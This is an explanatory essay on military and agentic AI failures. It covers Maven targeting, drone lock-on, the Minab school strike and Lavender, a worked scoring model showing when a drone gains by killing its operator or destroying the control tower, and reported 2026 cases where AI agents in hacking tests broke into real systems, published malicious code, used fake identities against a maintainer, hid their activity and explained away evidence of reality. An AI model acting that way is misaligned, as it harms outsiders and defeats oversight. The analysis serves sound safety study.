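Ukraine in 2022 is a clearer case. The models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, according to Bateman and Manson's interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026). The Americans gathered new satellite images, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and began to find Russian vehicles in the long columns heading for Kyiv. They passed the Ukrainians 267 potential targets on their busiest day, by Kraus's account. Retraining can therefore correct for distribution shift quickly if someone notices the problem and can collect new images. But the enemy keeps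 changing what the images show. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists decoys, along with snow and dense foliage, among the things known to hinder Maven.

No newer official accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024, so the current version may well do much better than 60%. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports dramatic improvement in the Maven Smart System, the platform officers use to view detections and plan strikes, but not specifically in the recognition software.

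Running recognition software on the drone itself has proved harder. Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones she had investigated. Engineers had retrained Maven's algorithms on pictures of Chinese warships, and in demonstrations the algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer. But sea spray on a drone boat's lens could interrupt tracking, and the companies that built the drones preferred their own software.

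People in the Pentagon nevertheless told Manson that they would accept more errors at sea than in a city. A detector does produce a smaller share of false alarms where most of the potential targets are hostile. Suppose that the snow-affected detector from the table works equally well on ships, and that 80 of the 100 ships in a war zone are hostile. It would raise 48 correct alarms and one false one, so about 2% of its alarms would be false, compared with 98% over land. This lower rate depends entirely on civilian ships having left the area.

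### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Most American cameras were pointing at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, reports, drawing on Manson's book, that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and has never released the results of a second review.

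If this account is right, Maven correctly identified a vehicle. The error, if the men were civilians as Barakat maintains, came when somebody had to decide whose vehicle it was. A more accurate detector would also have found it, and a less accurate one might have missed it and spared the men. By the diagnostic, the software worked as designed, and information about the people inside would have prevented the deaths. Nothing in the account suggests that Maven resisted anyone or had any model of the commander. This was an integration failure, in which a commander in the middle of a raid received a correct detection but too little other information.

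It can be hard to establish whether AI was used in a particular strike at all. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven had helped to identify targets. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres from a parked car that was hit. A spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication of AI use in the targeting, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those that used it. The car may also have been the intended target, in which case the death would be little evidence of how well the software recognises targets.

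### Somalia before and after Maven

Because records were lacking, Airwars compared all alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
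| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. More strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for the other 19. The change in the last row may be due to chance. If the true share of harmful strikes had stayed the same, a gap that large would still appear roughly three times in ten.

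Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve them. These changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI.

The comparison also assumes that Maven was in use after December 2017. Kraus's review suggests that the operators had unplugged it for at least part of that time.

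The headline of Shabibi's article for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), suggests a link that these numbers can't establish, and the article concedes that proving AI's role across many cases is "nigh impossible". The article is more convincing when it points out that Maven's supporters had promised more accurate targeting and less harm, and that the Somali figures show no sign of either. One Maven team member argued that ten civilians killed in a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul, which didn't use Maven, would have lived if the military had adopted the software sooner. That is also possible, but nobody can check it because the record doesn't show which strikes used AI.

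### Lock-on in the last few hundred metres

In Ukraine, both armies have mostly tried software that steers a drone to a target after a pilot has found and marked it on video. Ukrainians call this last-mile guidance, and it is less ambitious than software that searches for targets itself. It is useful because the video link often breaks just before impact, either from jamming or because the drone loses signal as it drops behind trees and hills.

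The software stores the marked piece of the picture and looks for the best match in each new frame, near the previous match. As the drone approaches, the target appears larger, turns and may disappear behind smoke. Many trackers update the stored picture to match. If the best match in one frame is a nearby wreck, the tracker may store the wreck and follow it from then on.

Something similar may have happened to the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition that gained automatic lock-on in the second half of 2023. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage showed hits on artillery and rocket launchers, but none on camouflaged targets.

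There is little evidence that Russia withdrew the feature, as some Western commentators inferred in early 2024. The Institute reports glitches in the lock-on mode but no withdrawal, and the published videos are a selective record because the army chooses which ones to release. The swerve looks like a brittle failure, since the tracker was still set to follow what the operator had marked.

Claims for the Ukrainian systems are much more favourable. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Such a rate depends heavily on which drones one counts. If 100 drones take off, 40 get close enough to lock on and 30 hit, the success rate is 75% among drones that lock on but 30% among all those launched.

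That distinction matters because getting close enough is a large part of the problem. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years told reporters in May 2025 that it was still "raw". Guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters struggled to get within range, lost moving targets, and could not recognise anything at 500 metres. The camera accounts for much of that last limit. For a camera with a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide,

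width of the target in pixels = 640 × width of the target ÷ (2 × distance)

A vehicle six metres long is about 4 pixels wide at 500 metres, 19 at 100 metres and 38 at 50 metres. At 100 metres, the drone, flying at 30 metres per second, is about three seconds from the vehicle. If the software locks on to the wrong object at that point, neither it nor the pilot has much time to correct the mistake.

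Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting software caught "less than half of the targets" because they were camouflaged. He expected it to work better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. He also said that an operator always orders the final strike, to protect civilians. Three months later, his company's co-owner described the ten drones near Chasiv Yar that supposedly attacked without an operator. The two accounts can both be true only if that test was an exception.

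Russia has been testing fuller autonomy as well. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described a group of six Russian drones that reportedly chose their own targets and needed no human authorisation to strike. Their wings were painted different colours so they could recognise one another.

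## The Minab school strike of 2026: old data in a fast targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. People approved the strike, reportedly after planning it with decision-support software called the Maven Smart System; no autonomous weapon chose the school. The error seems to have begun with a database entry that had been correct about ten years earlier, rather than with Project Maven's image recognition, which often misread pictures.

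The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the public account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to newspapers.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven and does much more than recognise objects. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The software also helps planners choose which unit should strike a target, with which munitions and from which direction.

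During the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officers do much of this work by clicking and dragging in a single program. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that large language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for them.

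People still have to approve each target. Somebody nominates it, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, signs off. Fixed sites that planners select in advance are called deliberate targets, and reviewers normally check these again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

The system's attraction is its speed. In May 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". But Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) also reports that synchronising targeting in the region takes hours, down from weeks. The "seconds" can therefore describe only some steps, probably not those in which a person checks what a building is used for.

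### A school on an old target list

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images show how the site changed.

| Year | Change at the site |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base share one compound |
| 2015–16 | A wall separates the building from the base, and it gets its own entrances |
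| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2022 | More walls separate what is now a medical clinic from the buildings around it |

This information was public. The school had a website and appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings. But American military records still labelled the site an IRGC facility, according to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

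The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the main American database of potential targets, and one agency is responsible for keeping each location's entry up to date. The school's entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA itself or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the war. The New York Times (2026) suggests that nobody updated it partly because Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

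It is unclear what the entry contained. One of the Post's sources said the building had been identified as a factory and approved as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the list, but did not know whether the missiles had hit the wrong building or the planners had mistaken the school for the depot. If the missiles were meant for a different building, outdated data might not be the cause. However, Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that the military's preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to outdated DIA target coding, which makes the old entry the best-supported explanation.

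Stale data differs from an ordinary mistake because nobody has to do anything wrong for it to appear. If a share *h* of sites changes use each year, then

chance that an entry *t* years old is out of date = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

If 2% of the correct entries became wrong each year, an invented rate, about 10% would be wrong after five years and 18% after ten. Like the error in Patriot's clock in 1991, this error grows with the time since the last reset, which here means somebody looking at the site again. Most changes of use would not turn a military building into a school, but the age of an entry is a simple guide to which ones need checking first.

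### The missed chances to correct it

Several people or systems apparently had the right information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike. The analyst's note went unheeded, partly because the military's systems did not exchange data. One of CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, but the findings never reached the target database. These may be two accounts of the same lapse.

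Three sources made a more serious allegation to CNN, that in the weeks before the war officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's target-development platform had such alerts built in. If so, the military had a way to find the oldest and riskiest entries and did not use it.

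The final review should have been another safeguard. According to Albergotti's sources, a reviewer who noticed something odd would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did. A reviewer who saw only the current image and the label "IRGC" would have had little reason to ask, because a walled building beside a naval base fits that label.

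Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. It is impossible to know whether they would have caught the error, but their job was to ask who uses a building, and that was the missing information.

### The strike and the death toll

The governor of the province said the strike came at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the war began. A father who lost two sons told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. He spoke in the presence of a local media organisation with ties to the government. The two times conflict, and a satellite image from about 10:30 that shows no damage is consistent with both.

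A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school. Just Security describes three strikes, the third probably nearby. The missiles were almost certainly Tomahawks, which the US Navy fires from ships. Video shows a Tomahawk hitting the adjacent naval facility that day, and fragments are consistent with the same type of missile. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks.

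President Trump nevertheless said in June, "I don't think it was us." The military has been vaguer. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack and that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to two reports of his testimony. Reuters had reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

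Counts of the dead differ.

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |
| Separate UN communication, July 2026 | At least 168, from information received and not a final count |
| Iranian state media, in March reports | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, in July reports | 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in all |

The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, so somebody may have confused the two. The UN mission's figure is the safest to use because the mission belongs to neither government. In July, senators wrote to the Pentagon that a toll above 175 would make the strike the deadliest American mistake for civilians since 1991, when the US bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people.

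### The argument over AI's part

In the first days after the strike, many critics blamed AI, and Claude in particular. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Citing the same newspaper, the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that this attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered version of Maven. There is no public evidence that a language model picked the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role.

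Faulty image recognition is not a good explanation either. Air Force Times mentions Maven's recognition errors in connection with Minab, but nothing suggests that software classified an image of the school as a base.

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compile target lists. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. A former senior defence official similarly told the Post that the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades and that the site was probably already on a list.

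In September, Bloomberg gave a less favorable account of the software, citing people involved in the internal review. They said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People left the old entry in the database, and Maven then put it on a short list for the first day. The listing may have made the entry look more trustworthy, although Maven had added no new information about who was in the building. Bloomberg's sources probably knew more than Albergotti's, since they took part in the review and spoke six months later. Albergotti may well be right that AI could have caught the error, but someone would have had to ask it to check the building.

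It is harder to tell whether the staff trusted the software or were in a hurry. If they assumed that Maven had checked the entry, this was automation bias. If they knew the intelligence was old and went ahead for "expediency", as CNN's sources say, they were not deceived, and the software had little to do with their decision. Both could be true of different people in a large headquarters. To settle this, the published inquiry would need to show who saw the warnings and what they believed Maven had done with them.

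That question also matters in law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Asser Institute considers the lapse so obvious that it would be hard to deny that those responsible at least consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US says it never intentionally targets civilians.

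### Lavender, a system for choosing people

The best-known earlier dispute about such software concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In a 2024 article for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Yuval Abraham cited Israeli intelligence officers who said the army knew that about 10% of the markings were wrong. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

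On those figures, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 wrong ones, and one officer could approve it all in under six hours. The check would have caught very few of the errors, because most men in Gaza are not militants.

The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If analysts did this, the 10% would matter much less, but the army was describing its rules rather than what Abraham's sources said happened in practice.

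The reported error at Minab came from an old entry about a building, unlike Lavender's, which came from a statistical judgement about people. In both cases a person's approval was the main protection against a wrong label, as it was when the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in 2003.

### How speed turns one old entry into a strike

The pressure at Minab came from the number of targets. By 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, American forces had hit 5,500 targets, an average of almost 460 a day. The crews of Patriot and Aegis had to decide within seconds or minutes because they thought a missile or an aircraft was coming at them, but the school at Minab had stood in the same place for years.

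Suppose that a team has time for 400 careful reviews a day, that each review always catches a civilian building, and that one entry in 200 hides such a building. These figures are invented. As long as reviewers pick entries at random,

mistaken strikes per day = (targets − reviews) × 1/200

| | Slow planning | Fast planning |
|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Targets reviewed carefully | 100 | 400 |
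| Targets not reviewed carefully | 0 | 600 |
| Civilian buildings among the proposed targets | 0.5 | 5 |
| Mistaken strikes | 0 | 3 |

The database's error rate and the reviewers' skill are the same in both columns. Planning ten times as many targets raises the expected number of mistaken strikes from zero to three a day, because reviewers had time to find every bad entry at the old pace but don't at the new one. A database can therefore look reliable for years and cause deaths as soon as software removes the time reviewers needed to catch its errors.

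Faster planning need not have this effect. Software is good at sorting entries by age, and if the reviewers in the example started with the oldest, their 400 reviews might catch most of the bad ones. The reported warnings matter so much because a short-staffed team could have used them to decide where to look.

The Post's sources describe conditions close to those in the right-hand column. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and the volume may have overwhelmed the analysts who updated the entries. Older targets may not have been vetted recently. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that keeping the data "current and accurate" was the biggest challenge.

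Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that compressed targeting cycles risk making human judgement procedural instead of reflective. Witnesses also warned Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Minab only partly supports the warning, because several of the missed chances came before the final approval, some of them years before Maven produced any list for this war.

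### Applying the diagnostic

As far as the public evidence shows, Maven worked as designed with the data it had. A correct entry would have prevented the deaths, since sites that reviewers recognise as schools come off the target list. There is no sign that the software hid the school's status, suppressed the warnings or otherwise resisted correction.

The fourth question, whether the system could represent its operators, is harder to answer here than in the earlier cases. Unlike a Patriot computer, a language model like Claude can describe a commander, an order and a decision to cancel a strike. But Claude's reported job in Maven was to help sift information, and nothing suggests that it influenced whether people reviewed this target. So the system's lack of resistance is only slightly more informative here than it is for a missile battery.

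The strike was an integration failure that began with stale data. If Bloomberg's sources are right, automation bias contributed. "Brittle" is not quite the right word for Maven itself, because even perfect planning software would have made the same recommendation if it had only the old entry. Its designers can still be criticised for making an entry easy to act on without making its age obvious.

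### What has changed since

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on another Bloomberg report, says that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more public information and has tightened procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

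These repairs are sensible, and they support Albergotti's claim that software could have helped. But once analysts expect Maven to flag bad entries, they may take the absence of a flag as proof that somebody has checked, much as the crew of *Gettysburg* took the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a missile. People may also ignore the flags, as they reportedly ignored the earlier warnings. Requiring a fresh check before anyone can approve an entry above a certain age would be more reliable, but slower. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an analyst who finds an error has to make sure someone fixes it there too.

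The military opened a further investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November midterm elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them since.

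## Machines that work against their instructions: the 2023 drone story and the AI agents of 2026

People had years to correct the error behind the Minab strike, and no machine interfered. The best-known story of a machine working against people is about a US Air Force simulation that never took place, in which a drone killed its operator. But in 2026, AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked real computer systems during tests, and faulty tests were only part of the reason.

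The case for expecting rogue weapons rests on how systems are trained and doesn't require malice or consciousness. If training rewards a system for results, anything that lowers its score is an obstacle, including a person who can stop it. A capable system might find a way to remove that person, though a simple one never will. On this view, Patriot and Phalanx never turned on their crews because they were too simple to do so, and their record is no evidence about their successors.

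### The drone that killed its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the drone story in May 2023 at a London summit of the Royal Aeronautical Society. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes the society's summary of the talk. In Hamilton's account, the drone earned points in training for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each attack. The drone lost points whenever the operator refused an attack, so it killed the operator. The trainers then added a penalty for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

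Headlines about a "killer" drone followed, much like those about a "rogue" drone in Libya two years earlier. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), the society added a correction on 2 June, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, even in simulation. An Air Force spokesperson also denied the story. The War Zone noted that headquarters might not have known about an obscure virtual test at Hamilton's base, but no evidence for the story remained after Hamilton withdrew it. The thought experiment's originator is still unknown.

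Hamilton did not withdraw the warning. He said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome". He had also warned in 2022 that AI was "very brittle", so he evidently took both kinds of failure seriously.

Other experts were more sceptical. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*, Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, said he did not think it could have happened as Hamilton described, and that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught it. Scharre said that systems trained by reward often do surprising things because they take directions literally or find a loophole in the scoring, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controller. One program that learned to play Tetris paused the game just before the last brick fell so that it could never lose.

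Scharre is probably right about how such behaviour usually arises, but his explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because a drone might not have to understand its operator to destroy the tower. The Tetris program paused the game without having to understand losing, and destroying the tower is the same kind of loophole, since each action prevents the event that would lower the score.

### When removing the veto pays

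Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys. It finds 10 sites on a mission, and the operator vetoes 30% of its attacks. If the drone obeys, it destroys seven sites and scores 70. If it gives up one attack to kill the operator, nobody can veto the others, so it destroys nine sites and scores 90.

More generally, let *N* be the number of sites, *R* the points for each, *v* the share of attacks vetoed and *P* the penalty for harming the operator. Then

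score for obeying = *N* × *R* × (1 − *v*)

score for killing the operator = (*N* − 1) × *R* − *P*

and killing the operator pays when

*N* × *R* × *v* > *R* + *P*

The left side is the number of points the drone loses to the vetoes, and the right side is the number it would lose by getting rid of them. Here the drone loses 30 points to the vetoes, so any penalty above 20 protects the operator. But even a penalty of 50 stops working once a mission has more than 20 sites, because the points lost to vetoes grow with the length of the mission while the penalty stays fixed. Trainers who tested only short missions would not see the problem.

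The penalty also does nothing to protect the tower. The next table assumes that destroying the tower costs one attack too.

| Scoring rule | Drone obeys | Drone kills the operator | Drone destroys the tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 per site, minus 50 for killing the operator | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| The same, plus 10 for each veto obeyed | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| 10 per approved site only, minus 50 for killing the operator | 70 | −50 | 0 |

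The first two rows reproduce Hamilton's story. In the third, the drone earns as much for holding fire as for a hit, so obeying gives the highest score however many attacks the operator vetoes. But the drone can also earn points by proposing targets the operator will veto, such as hospitals. The fourth rule closes this loophole by rewarding only approved attacks. It also gives the drone no reason to kill the operator or cut the link, because it could then no longer get approval. It would still reward a drone that could forge an approval or mislead the operator into giving one.

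This is **reward misspecification**, in which training improves a score that differs from what people want. Designers can also put some limits outside the scoring. The War Zone asked why the imagined trainers deducted points for attacks on friendly forces when they could have used geofencing, which blocks attacks in a set area. Such a block works no matter how many points an attack would earn, provided that the designers thought of everything that needed protecting and the drone cannot alter the block.

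The story also makes sense only if the drone's control mode lets it fire unless someone stops it, as Patriot's automatic mode does. If the drone needed the operator's approval for each attack and could not bypass that requirement, killing the operator would leave it unable to fire.

### What a machine would need

The drone in the example chooses between three options that a person wrote down for it. A real machine would have to find the harmful option itself, and for that it would need:

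1. a model of its operators, or at least of the connection between them and the vetoes;
2. actions that can affect them or their means of control;
3. a planner, or a training process, that finds the route from those actions to a higher score.

The first requirement can be very modest if the machine learns by trial and error. If a simulation contains an operator whom the drone can hit, and the vetoes stop when it does, the drone may hit the operator by accident, score well and do it again. If the vetoes have no source within the simulation, the drone cannot learn this by trial and error. A planner with general knowledge could still infer that hitting the operator would stop the vetoes, because it may already represent what operators do and how radio links work.

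The weapons in the earlier cases fall well short of this list, as far as their software is publicly known.

| System | Model of its operators | Actions that affect them | A way to find the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Aegis | Console and launcher settings only | Missiles that can hit their own side | None known; people wrote the rules |
| Phalanx | None known | Gunfire that can hit nearby ships | None known; people wrote the rules |
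| Drones with target recognition | None known | Attacks on anyone in the search area | None known; training taught them to recognise objects |
| Maven Smart System with Claude | Claude can describe commanders and orders | Its outputs can influence officers | Claude can plan, but its reported job was to sift information |

All the armed systems meet the second condition, since any weapon can hit its own side. None meets the other two in a way that would let it act like the drone in Hamilton's story, even with a badly designed reward. Agents built on language models come much closer, because they can describe people and their intentions and plan over hundreds of steps.

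### The agents that left their exercises

The tests in 2026 were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that ran the tests, left them connected. Anthropic disclosed this in July after reviewing 141,006 runs. The review found three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth in records the review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

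The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident that July. The internet access in its test was deliberate, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Agent | How it came to target outsiders | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, in Anthropic's tests | It planned to reach its target through a public software library | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
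| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had a similar name to the fictional target | Downloaded the company's user data and deleted records |
| An internal Anthropic research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours, and it searched for a replacement | Broke into several outside systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It could not abort its task | Broke into outside systems |
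| Claude Mythos 5, in AISI's test | It looked for a way into its target through other people's software | Submitted malicious code to a public project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it |

Other developers' models did similar things. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of its own case, lists incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. The Meta incident happened while an outside company was testing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model, and Google's model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

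AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The project's maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

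Errors in the tests explain part of this. In some of AISI's runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the exercise without going outside it. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed their training made such an instruction unnecessary. But Mythos 5 also went outside the exercise in runs where it had everything it needed to solve it as intended.

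### Evidence of reality, discounted

Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement and attributed the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. It also admitted that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude said it believed.

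One test supports the change of view, because it shows that the model could recognise evidence from real systems but almost never did so during the task. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly recognised evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

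Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the record and edited what it had seen. In replays that began just before the model committed to publishing the package, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on acting outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When told plainly that the system was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

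The effect of a reminder to stay within the exercise faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

The result was worse in AISI's replays, where Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on. They added as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four clarifications, when asked separately, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in every one of 25 replays. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

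Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, models cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. All the bad arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation.

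Newer models did better, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the same models, in the same order, tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60%, 1% and 0.3% of the time. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. AISI also found that newer Claude models more often recognised tests of their alignment (whether they act as people intend), so part of the improvement may be that they behave better when observed.

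### Rogue, brittle or both?

A good case for calling Mythos 5 rogue starts with its competence. In Anthropic's incident, it pursued one plan through repeated obstacles in a run of 1,881 actions. It formed aims nobody had given it, such as getting strangers to install malicious software. Its errors also consistently led it to continue, whereas a merely confused system should sometimes have mistaken a simulated target for a real one and stopped unnecessarily.

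It also had some understanding of the people watching it. In follow-up questions, Anthropic found that the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. In AISI's test, an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless after somebody challenged it. One agent also left messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. Anthropic found neither concealment nor cooperation in its own four incidents.

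The argument for a brittle failure is that the agents were still trying to solve the exercise people had set, and Anthropic found no goals beyond it. The agents in its tests had also been told, falsely, that there was no internet access, and in an ordinary exercise of this kind they would be right to guess that everything is simulated. The live connection was therefore a distribution shift. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example. Its error was mainly a misidentification, though a reckless one, because it recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

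The internal research model is even better evidence for this side. In replays, Anthropic gave it a command for ending the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. It used the command every time, within four steps of discovering that its target had shut down. A machine that would do anything to reach its goal would have carried on. But the model may have stopped by luck in the original incident, since it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

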